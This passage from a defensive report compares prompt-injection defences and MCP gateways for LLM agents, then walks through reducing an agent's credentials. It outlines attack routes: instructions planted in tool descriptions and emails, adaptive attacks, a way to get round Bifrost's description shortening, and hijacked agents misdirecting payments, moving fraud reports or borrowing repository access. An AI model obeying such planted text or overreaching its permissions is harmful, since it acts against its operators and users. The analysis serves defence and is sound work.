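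| Defence | Tasks finished without attack | Tasks finished under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 60.8% | 53.6% | 24 of 629 |
| SecureClaw | 60.8% | 56.6% | 4 of 629 |
| CaMeL | 29.9% | 31.0% | 0 of 629 |

SecureClaw was at least as good as Progent in every column. Choosing between SecureClaw and CaMeL involves a tradeoff, because CaMeL stopped the remaining four attacks but finished only about half as many tasks.

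Whether SecureClaw's extra usefulness justifies its extra risk depends on how much harm a successful attack does. Suppose 1% of tasks contain an attack. Over a million tasks, SecureClaw would finish about 310,000 more than CaMeL, and 64 more of the 10,000 attacks would succeed. CaMeL is then the better choice only if a successful attack does almost 5,000 times as much harm as a finished task does good. The harm is probably below that level for an agent that drafts emails, but it may be above it for one with access to a company's bank account. An attacker who adapts to SecureClaw could also succeed more often, which would make CaMeL the better choice at a lower level of harm.

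The 56.6% is probably a few points too high. Ma and Schmid repeated the attacked banking and Slack tasks twice, and the published run had the highest task success of the three on both. The agent finished 56.3% of the banking tasks in the published run, then 52.1% and 51.4% in the repeats.

Some of the measured usefulness also depends on trusted code that replaces reference names with the real values, both in tool calls and before scoring. In a separate set of runs, turning this replacement off lowered task success without an attack from 56.7% to 46.4%. The scorer expects the exact address or name, so some of those failures may be tasks the agent had in effect done correctly.

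### Removing one mechanism at a time

Ma and Schmid tested what each mechanism contributes by switching them off in turn on a small part of AgentLeak, with 24 attacked scenarios for each version.

| Version | Leaks in messages between agents | Leaks in shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Both mechanisms | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Without the executor's check | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Without reference names | 5 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
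| Without either | 6 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

The reference names prevent these leaks. The executor doesn't help, as expected, because a leak between two agents never passes through it. The sample is small, and if reference names had no effect, a difference of five or more in 24 would still occur by chance about 5% of the time.

Faramesh provides stronger evidence because it controls actions but leaves plaintext with the agent. Over all 496 attacked scenarios, private data leaked into messages between agents in 92.7% of runs with Faramesh, the same rate as with no defence. SecureClaw had one such leak (0.2%). El Yagoubi and colleagues count any private data that an agent passes on without needing to, even if it stays inside the company's own system, so these percentages are not rates of theft.

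Ma and Schmid tested the executor by attacking the commit step directly. It rejected all 25 kinds of tampering they tried, such as changing the recipient after the preview or using an authorisation twice, and accepted four legitimate requests. In a separate payment test, all four manipulated payments went through with the executor's check off, and none did with it on. Reference names could not have stopped these payments, because an agent can misdirect a payment without reading the account number.

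### What the zeros cover

No attack succeeded in 2,000 ASB runs, so at 95% confidence the true success rate for attacks of the same kind could be as high as 0.18%. In ASB, the attacker adds a malicious tool to the agent's toolkit and tries to get the agent to use it. A policy that permits only the agent's ordinary tools will block that tool however the attacker words the request. The result therefore confirms that the check works, but the 88.9% task success rate is more informative.

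Ma and Schmid used only the five ASB attacks that put the malicious instruction in the user's own prompt. ASB, by Zhang and colleagues, also includes attacks through tool results, poisoned memory, a hidden trigger in the system prompt, and combinations of these. On AgentDojo, Ma and Schmid used one fixed attack, a message claiming that the attacker's task has to come first.

Testing with fixed attacks tends to make a defence look stronger than it is. Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that it is very easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack but still isn't robust. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. Across several defences, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%.

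Most defences that have failed this way depend on a model to recognise or resist bad text. SecureClaw's executor doesn't interpret text, so persuasive wording has no effect on it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports no evidence that controls on actions would fail in the same way, but it also finds no standard, independent test of whether they do. An attacker who knows SecureClaw would probably look for a harmful request that the policy allows instead of better wording.

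The four successful AgentDojo attacks were of this type. In three, the action was permitted but the attacker had chosen the recipient or other party. In the fourth, the agent applied a permitted action to the wrong item in the user's workspace. Ma and Schmid suggest policies that tie each action to particular people and objects, but these are difficult to know in advance when the task is vague. *AutoDojo* (2026), which tested ten defences, found under-specified tasks particularly vulnerable.

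Of the 16 leaks on AgentLeak, 15 were in the final answer to the user, a channel that has to stay open. SecureClaw blocks altered or repeated requests if every action goes through the executor and the request format includes every relevant detail. It reduces but does not eliminate misuse that the policy allows and disclosure through summaries and answers.

Reference names also protect only the fields marked as sensitive. When Ma and Schmid made the gateway miss a random 1% of those fields, protected values leaked in 18 of 496 attacked scenarios. At 10%, they leaked in 65. Marking too many fields had little effect on usefulness. With up to 20% of the harmless fields marked as well, the agent still finished about 82% of its tasks, and no protected value leaked.

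### Showing every tool or revealing tools on request

GatewayBench studies gateways for MCP, the standard for linking agents to tools. These gateways put the tools of many servers behind one connection and forward the agent's calls. A flattened gateway shows the agent every tool at the start, with its name, description and input format. A hierarchical gateway shows only a few tools for finding and running the others. In Strata, for example, the agent searches for an action, asks for its details and then has the gateway run it.

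*GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares four flattened gateways (AWS's AgentCore, agentgateway, LiteLLM and Lunar) with three hierarchical ones (Enkrypt, Strata and Bifrost), nearly always in their default configuration. It takes 450 tasks from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which simulates more than 50 services, including Gmail and PayPal. Some tasks are harmless, and some come from a malicious user. In 150 tasks, the user is honest but an attacker has planted instructions, either in a tool's description (102) or in data such as an email (48). *GatewayBench* calls these planted instructions indirect attacks.

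The tests used three agents: OpenAI's Agents SDK (a toolkit for building agents) with GPT-5.1, the same toolkit with the more capable GPT-5.4, and OpenClaw with GPT-5.1. The table gives the mean for each type of gateway when the agent has only the tools its task needs.

| Agent | Flattened: tasks finished | Flattened: indirect attacks succeeding | Hierarchical: tasks finished | Hierarchical: indirect attacks succeeding |
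|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents SDK, GPT-5.1 | 75.3% | 60.5% | 47.5% | 19.6% |
| Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.2% | 85.1% | 30.9% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.1 | 86.7% | 42.5% | 71.8% | 15.6% |

With OpenClaw, the figure is 42.5% for flattened gateways and 15.6% for hierarchical ones. With the Agents SDK and GPT-5.1, it is 60.5% for flattened gateways and 19.6% for hierarchical ones. The difference between the 42.5% and the 19.6% is not due to the gateway alone, because those two figures come from different agents.

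The plot shows the same six points, with F for flattened and H for hierarchical. The best position is the bottom right, where the agent finishes its tasks and attacks fail.

```
Indirect attacks succeeding (%)
60 |                                   F GPT-5.1, Agents SDK
55 |
50 |
45 |                           GPT-5.4, Agents SDK F
40 |                             GPT-5.1, OpenClaw F
35 |
30 |                         GPT-5.4, Agents SDK H
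25 |
20 |        H GPT-5.1, Agents SDK
15 |                                H GPT-5.1, OpenClaw
   +---------------------------------------------------
    40        50        60        70        80        90
                Harmless tasks finished (%)
```

With GPT-5.4, moving from flattened to hierarchical gateways lowered attack success by 16.3 points and task success by 2.1 points, a ratio of nearly 8 to 1. With GPT-5.1, the ratio was much worse, at about 1.8 to 1 with OpenClaw and 1.5 to 1 with the Agents SDK. Zheng and colleagues ran each test only once, so a difference as small as 2.1 points may be noise.

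The averages also hide large differences between products. With GPT-5.4, agentgateway and Bifrost both finished 86.7% of the tasks, but indirect attacks succeeded 46.0% of the time through agentgateway and 21.3% through Bifrost. Enkrypt, which is also hierarchical, let 38.0% through.

### Why a weaker model pays more

When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5.4 in the Agents SDK, again with no extra tools, mean task success fell by 11.9 points with flattened gateways (from 87.2% to 75.3%) and by 37.6 points with hierarchical ones (from 85.1% to 47.5%). Enkrypt did worst, but even without it the hierarchical average fell by 24.7 points.

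A hierarchical gateway adds steps to every task, and the model can fail at each one. If a task needs three extra steps and the model gets each right 98% of the time, it completes all three in 94% of tasks. At 85% per step, it completes all three in only 61%. In Strata and Enkrypt, GPT-5.1 often skipped the search step and called tools whose names it had made up. Bifrost requires the agent to write short Python programs, and GPT-5.1 made line-break errors that stopped the programs from running.

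The surrounding program matters as well. With OpenClaw instead of the Agents SDK, GPT-5.1's average through hierarchical gateways rose from 47.5% to 71.8%.

A restriction that adds no steps may not have this effect. SecureClaw lets the agent call tools as usual. On ASB, the small open model Qwen3-8B finished 94.2% of the tasks, more than any of the larger models tested with it.

An agent can also look safe because it fails at ordinary work. For example, an agent that can't find the payment tool can't make a payment for an attacker. When GPT-5.1 ran through Enkrypt, only 11.3% of indirect attacks succeeded, but the agent finished only 23.3% of its harmless tasks. Zheng and colleagues rightly call this capability collapse. An operator who chose Enkrypt for its low attack success rate would lose much of that protection by upgrading to GPT-5.4, with which 38.0% of the attacks succeeded.

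### When hiding tools helps the agent

The effect of hiding tools on usefulness depends on how many tools there are. Zheng and colleagues added up to 1,500 irrelevant tools from real servers. With GPT-5.4, average task success through flattened gateways fell from 87.2% to 83.3%, while success through hierarchical gateways stayed at about 85%, so hiding tools no longer reduced usefulness.

Hierarchical gateways also saved time and money when there were many extra tools. A flattened gateway sends the whole tool list to the model at every turn, so with 1,500 extra tools each turn took about 233,000 tokens (the units of text for which providers charge), against 12,600 for a hierarchical gateway. The average task took 64.1 seconds with a flattened gateway and 38.7 with a hierarchical one. With no extra tools, flattened gateways were faster, at 20.8 seconds against 30.1.

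Offering a search tool alongside the full list, as AgentCore does, had almost no effect. The agents used the search in at most 19 of 1,800 runs.

### Where the hidden instruction arrives

Hierarchical gateways are safer than flattened ones almost entirely against malicious tool descriptions. With GPT-5.4, these attacks succeeded about 54% of the time through flattened gateways and 31% through hierarchical ones. When the malicious instruction was in data such as an email, the success rates were within about 3 points of each other. A hierarchical gateway can keep a poisoned description away from the agent, but it still passes on whatever a tool returns.

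The overall figures therefore depend on the mix of attacks. Tool descriptions account for 68% of the indirect attacks in GatewayBench. If they accounted for 32%, the 16-point gap with GPT-5.4 would shrink to about 9. An operator who connects only tools written by its own staff but lets the agent read mail from strangers should expect little of the benefit.

The attacks also weren't designed for hierarchical gateways. Chen and colleagues refined each one over up to ten rounds against a stand-in agent, such as the Agents SDK with GPT-5.1, and then kept it fixed. This may be one reason that agent did so badly with flattened gateways. Bifrost protects the agent partly by shortening descriptions, which removes the malicious text, but the agent can ask for the full version. An attacker who knew this could move the instruction to the part Bifrost keeps, or give the agent a reason to ask for the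 rest.

### Two studies without a common scale

With SecureClaw, GPT-4o-mini finished 56.6% of the attacked AgentDojo tasks. With hierarchical gateways, GPT-5.4 finished 60.0% of its tasks under indirect attack. The models, tasks and attacks differ, so these similar figures don't show that the two restrictions reduce usefulness by about the same amount. With one model, SecureClaw finished 56.6%, 74.6% and 88.9% of attacked tasks on its three benchmarks, a 32-point spread that the strength of the restriction doesn't explain.

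The benchmarks also define "attack success" differently. In ASB, an attack succeeds if the agent uses the attacker's tool. In AgentLeak, it succeeds if the agent shares data unnecessarily, and in DTap, if the attacker's goal is achieved in the simulated service, such as a completed payment. A fair comparison would run SecureClaw and the seven gateways on the same tasks, with the same model and attackers who adapt to each design.

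### A hidden tool is still a permitted tool

SecureClaw's executor blocks actions that the policy does not allow. By default, a hierarchical gateway mostly changes what the agent sees. Hiding a connected tool does not reduce the agent's authority, because the agent can still run it through a general tool ("execute_action" in Strata, "executeToolCode" in Bifrost) and the gateway's credentials keep the same scope.

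The attacks by malicious users support this. With GPT-5.4, they succeeded 44.7% of the time through hierarchical gateways and 44.2% through flattened ones. An agent that has accepted a harmful request looks up the tool it needs, just as it would for a harmless one.

To block such an action, an operator has to disconnect the tool, narrow the credential behind it, or have the gateway refuse the call. The agent then also can't do any legitimate work that needs the same tool, permission or call.

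## Reducing a gateway's authority after deployment

An operator can remove a permission without harming the agent's work if the work never needed it. It is hard to know which permissions the work needs on the day a gateway goes live, but after a few weeks the gateway's log shows which operations the agent uses. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and five national cyber agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends limiting agents to the access they need.

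### What the agencies ask for

The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to widen the agents' access in stages. The agencies' main requests about authority leave much to the operator's discretion.

| Subject | What the agencies ask for | What the operator has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The minimum that the task requires, checked at every request | How to find the minimum |
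| Credential lifetime | Credentials that expire when the job is complete | How long that is |
| Identity | A separate identity for each agent, and no access for any agent or key missing from a central registry | How often to compare the registry with the agents actually running |
| Isolation | High-risk agents in separate domains, with no write access to logs | Which agents count as high-risk |
| Revocation | Withdrawal of extra rights as soon as a sub-task ends, and automatic restrictions after unexpected behaviour | What counts as unexpected |

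Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, a legal summary, reports that the guidance makes more than 100 recommendations in 30 pages. Most are a line or two long. The guidance gives no token lifetime in minutes and no interval between reviews, which is understandable in a text for everyone from software vendors to defence organisations. But some of the gaps go beyond missing numbers. For example, a credential that expires with the job suits an agent that patches one server, but not one that sorts incoming mail, because that job never ends.

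In one scenario in the guidance, an agent sorts support tickets and looks up account details. The organisation connects another company's scheduling component and gives it broad access at start-up without a thorough review. An attacker compromises the component and can then use account-management functions, because the system relies on old authorisation decisions instead of checking each request. The attacker then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The organisation could have narrowed the component's access at any time before the attack, but it had no routine for doing so.

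### How authority grows

Operators add permissions promptly because a missing one stops the agent's work and somebody complains. They seldom remove any, since unnecessary permissions go unnoticed, as the gaps in OpenClaw's list of forbidden settings did.

According to *PRISM* (2026), a proposal for trimming agents' tools, most systems authorise an agent once per session and give it every tool on the connected servers. If a server's developer later adds a tool, the agent may get it without any decision by the operator. In Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials*, Orchid co-founder Roy Katmor illustrates the result with an agent that helps new employees start work and connects to HR, payroll, ticketing and several internal applications. Each connection has its own token, key or account, and together they come to permit far more than the agent's original job.

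Agents that nobody uses can also keep their access. Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* reports that 65.4% of "agentic chatbots" had never been used, though their access remained active. These are chat assistants, such as custom GPTs, that employees have connected to company data and services. The report also finds that 51% of these chatbots' external actions rely on hard-coded credentials, meaning a fixed key in the chatbot's settings. The alternative is OAuth, a standard that lets users grant limited access without handing over a password or key.

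Token Security sells identity security for agents, so alarming figures help its business. It says the data come from its customers' environments but does not state how many customers or chatbots it examined, over what period, or how. (Token Security also paid for a survey of 418 IT and security professionals, which the Cloud Security Alliance ran in January 2026, but that is a separate study.) The 65.4% would include a chatbot created the day before the count, and it does not measure how powerful the idle credentials are. The 51% is a share of actions, so a few chatbots with many actions could account for much of it. Both findings are plausible, but neither is a reliable estimate for companies in general.

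The explanation for the fixed keys is more convincing than the percentage. Itamar Apelblat, Token Security's chief executive, points out in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026) that a fixed key is the fastest way to get a demonstration working. The person setting up the chatbot is often a business user who knows about passwords and API keys but not OAuth.

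### A ticket gateway, step by step

Suppose a company has 20 queues of support tickets. Every hour, an agent reads the new tickets, labels them and moves each to the right team's queue. Its gateway starts with one permanent key to the ticket service. All the numbers are invented. The last column multiplies operations, queues and hours of validity to estimate roughly how much access the credentials give over 30 days.

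| Step | Read operations | Write operations | Queues | Hours valid | Operations × queues × hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One permanent key | 10 | 14 | 20 | 720 | 345,600 |
| Keep only what the work needs | 4 | 3 | 6 | 720 | 30,240 |
| Separate keys for reading and writing | 4 | 3 | 6 | 720 each | 30,240 |
| Another process makes the changes | 4 | 3 | 6 | 720 each | 30,240 |
| Short-lived tokens | 4 | 3 | 6 | 180 reading, 60 writing | 5,400 |
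| Remove two idle queues | 4 | 3 | 4 | 180 reading, 60 writing | 3,600 |

The operator first lists the 24 operations the key permits, which include deleting tickets, exporting the customer list and replying to customers. The operator also has to find out who else uses the key. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys. If three agents share a key, the ticket service's log combines their activity, and the operator can't tell which operations each agent needs. Each agent therefore needs its own key before the operator can compare the operations it is permitted with those it needs.

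Over the next 30 days, the agent uses eight operations on six queues. The four read operations list new tickets, open a ticket, list the labels and list the queues. The other four add a label, remove a label, move a ticket and edit a ticket. The operator removes the 16 unused operations and the 14 unused queues.

The eighth operation, editing, can change any field of a ticket, but the log shows that the agent used it only to change labels, which a narrower operation could have done. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite an experiment with 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes training agents to stay with weaker tools and to retry after a temporary failure instead of switching to a stronger one. In the meantime, the operator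 can remove the editing operation, which leaves seven.

A log of use is therefore only a first estimate of what the agent needs. *PRISM* makes the same objection to pruning permissions by frequency of use, since frequent use does not show that the task requires them. If someone hijacked the agent during those 30 days, the log would also show the attacker's operations as ordinary use.

Next, the operator replaces the key with two, one for reading and one for writing. The gateway's total authority stays the same, but someone who steals the reading key can't change anything. The remaining permissions roughly match what Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends for ticket agents in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*. He would let them read the queue and write only to routing and labels.

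### Letting another process make the changes

The operator then takes the writing key away from the process that serves the agent. The agent can only propose a change, and a second process checks the proposal and applies it.

GitHub uses this arrangement in Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents on code repositories. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the agent can read from GitHub but can only add its intended changes to a buffer. After the agent stops, ordinary code discards operations that the workflow's author did not allow, enforces a limit on how many can go through, and removes secrets and unwanted content such as web addresses. A separate job with write permission then carries out the remaining operations. Because the checks run after the agent finishes, a hijacked agent presumably can't adjust its proposal in response to a refusal during the same run.

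GitHub claims that even a fully compromised agent cannot directly modify a repository, but a hijacked agent can still indirectly cause any change that the checks accept. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* says that the agent's calls "request real actions" and are not previews, and that some configurations publish text or merge code automatically. The main benefit of separating the agent from write access is that the checks can apply to the complete set of changes. By default, a workflow can create one issue and make at most five calls to add labels.

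In the ticket example, the second process accepts only labels from a fixed list, changes only tickets that have arrived since the last run, and allows at most three changes per ticket. If ten tickets arrive each hour, it makes at most 30 changes per run. This step reduces the number of tickets a hijacked agent could move from all 5,000 in the six queues to ten. The product in the table stays at 30,240, so such a measure can fail to reflect a large reduction in what an agent can do.

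The list of permitted proposals can also be too short for the job. GitHub's connection to Jira, a ticket system, can create a ticket, add a label or comment, and change the summary or description. It cannot assign tickets or set priorities, so a company that sorts tickets in those ways would have to build that part itself.

For riskier work, a person can review what an agent proposes before it is carried out. Thakker would let an agent propose changes to a company's infrastructure but put them through the same review as an engineer's changes. Reviewing every label, however, would take more time than the agent saves.

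### Short-lived tokens and idle queues

The agent works for only part of each hour, so permanent keys are valid for much longer than necessary. The operator replaces them with a 15-minute read token and a 5-minute write token, both issued at each run. Over 720 runs, the read tokens are valid for a total of 180 hours and the write tokens for 60. As with Hartman's broker, this limits someone who steals a token more than it limits a hijacked agent, and the software that issues the tokens has to keep a stronger credential.

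The reduction takes effect only when someone cancels the two permanent keys. They are easy to forget because nothing uses them any more, and the case of the master key that LiteLLM's staff forgot to cancel shows the possible consequences.

Two months later, the company discontinues a product, and its two queues receive no more tickets. The operator finds the unused permissions for those queues in a monthly comparison of granted and used permissions, and removes them. The measure is now about 1% of its original value. The risk has probably not fallen by 99%, because the measure counts deleting a ticket and listing labels equally, though deleting a ticket can do far more harm.

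A hijacked agent may have written an instruction into its memory, a shared configuration file or a reply template, and the next session would read it even if the old tokens had been cancelled. Thakker therefore recommends cleaning everything the agent could write to after an attack. This is easier when the agent is allowed fewer write operations.

### Work that comes once a year

If an agent needs an operation once a year on average, at random times, the chance that a 30-day log contains no use of it is e^(−30/365), or about 92%. For an operation it needs once a quarter, the chance is about 72%. A log from June will never contain year-end work. A log covering a full year would include it, but every unnecessary permission would remain for that year.

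Staff who know the calendar are a better source. Suppose the company revises its labels every January, and the agent then has to relabel old tickets in bulk. The operator can record this operation, one of the 16 removed, as approved but inactive and switch it on for eight hours in January. On the table's measure, one operation on four queues for eight hours comes to 1 × 4 × 8 = 32, compared with 1 × 4 × 8,760 = 35,040 for leaving it on all year. If an unforeseen need arises, the gateway should stop and notify a named person, because an unexplained failure encourages people to look for a way around the limit.

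Parkinson and colleagues propose a system that handles such loans automatically. Each agent has a small permanent baseline and an envelope, the larger set of permissions it may borrow. In their example, a loan lasts up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing, and it uses up a budget at a rate of

s × Σ hw per minute.

The sum covers all the borrowed permissions. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration, and h rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier s depends on how many of three risky properties the session has: text from untrusted sources, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something outside. It is 1.5 for one property and 3 for two. The system refuses any request that would add the third, whatever the budget.

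In a simulated attack, a hijacked coding agent borrows access to one private repository per minute. It gains access to eight and keeps each for 11 to 18 minutes before its budget runs out. It also tries twice to publish to a public repository, but the system refuses. The refusals, rather than the budget, prevent the leak, since an agent can copy eight repositories in much less than 11 minutes. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the budget limits exposure, not harm. They chose the numbers to illustrate the idea and leave open whether agents would take the costs into account.

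### When the service offers only a broad key

People use broad credentials because some services can't issue narrow ones, or because broad ones are easier. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant summarising the open issues in one GitHub repository. The task needs only two tools that read that repository. With a classic access token that has the "repo" scope, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. GitHub offers a finer-grained token that would restrict it to the one repository, so here the operator only has to change the token type.

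If the ticket service could not limit a key to certain queues, the gateway would have to filter the requests itself, as Red Hat's gateway would for Slack, and anyone who stole its key could reach all 20 queues. The operator can sometimes limit the key indirectly by creating a separate account in the ticket service that is a member of only the four teams concerned.

Operators also have limited control over how long credentials last. GitHub's installation tokens, which an app can restrict to named repositories, expire after one hour. An operator who wants a 15-minute limit has to revoke the token early or send every call through a gateway that stops forwarding calls by then. For services that accept only permanent keys, Thakker considers such a gateway the only way to keep the key from the agent. However, this puts more keys in one place, with the dangers that LiteLLM's users experienced.

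### Exceptions and wider access

Suppose the company's app gets an update that lets customers send a screenshot instead of describing an error. The agent may not open attachments, so it can't sort these tickets. The next month, the gateway refuses 60 requests, 45 of them to open screenshots. Staff have to sort the tickets by hand, and a staff member may eventually give the agent a full key to clear the backlog. Parkinson and colleagues expect users to approve broad increases in authority when narrow limits hold up their work.

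The operator needs to notice this before the staff lose patience. Surapani and colleagues argue that a system of minimal permissions should be judged by its false refusals, its delays and its burden on users, as well as by the attacks it stops. In this example, 45 of the 60 refusals were false. A sensible first response is an exception that names the operation, the queues, a responsible person and an end date, such as permission to open attachments in the four queues for one week.

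An exception that keeps recurring should become part of the agent's normal access. Under the elastic design, the system would propose this when the agent has borrowed a permission in a set share of its recent tasks, and the owner would decide. Repeated use shows that the work needs the permission, but not that granting it permanently is safe. Attachments are a fairly easy case because the agent already reads customers' data and text from strangers, and attachments give it no new way to send anything out. Adding a fifth read operation raises the product from 3,600 to 4,320.

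Permission to reply to customers would be different, because the agent would then have private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. Thakker would send a support agent's replies through a controlled channel. Revoking the agent's access to customer data just before it replies would not help, because the data would still be in the model's context. For this reason, Parkinson and colleagues treat a risky property as present until the session ends and the system discards its context, even if the agent gave up the permission earlier.

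### What the task itself needs

After all these steps, the agent can still read every ticket in four queues and label or move the new ones. It needs this access to do its job, so comparing its permissions with the log will not show that the access can be removed. An injected instruction in a ticket could make the agent move a fraud report to a queue that nobody checks at weekends, and the request would look like any other move. An operator can reduce the authority a task needs only by changing the task or the target service.

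In the ticket example, the service could send each new ticket and its attachments to the gateway instead of letting the agent fetch them. The labels and queue descriptions could go into the agent's standing instructions. The agent would then need no read operations, so the product would fall from 4,320 to 720. A hijacked agent could read only the ten tickets in its current run, instead of everything in the four queues.

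Changes to the task need more care. If the operator removes the agent's permission to move tickets and has a fixed rule move them according to their label, the agent can still cause any move by choosing the label. This change lowers the floor only if some labels have no automatic effect. For example, the company could have staff handle everything the agent labels as spam, so that a hijacked agent couldn't make a complaint disappear that way. If 3% of the 7,200 monthly tickets got this label, staff would have about seven to check each day.

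The agencies also advise organisations to consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent, or needs doing at all. A form where customers choose the product and problem type could sort many tickets without a model. The agent would need no authority for those tickets, though some customers would choose the wrong category and somebody would have to move their tickets.
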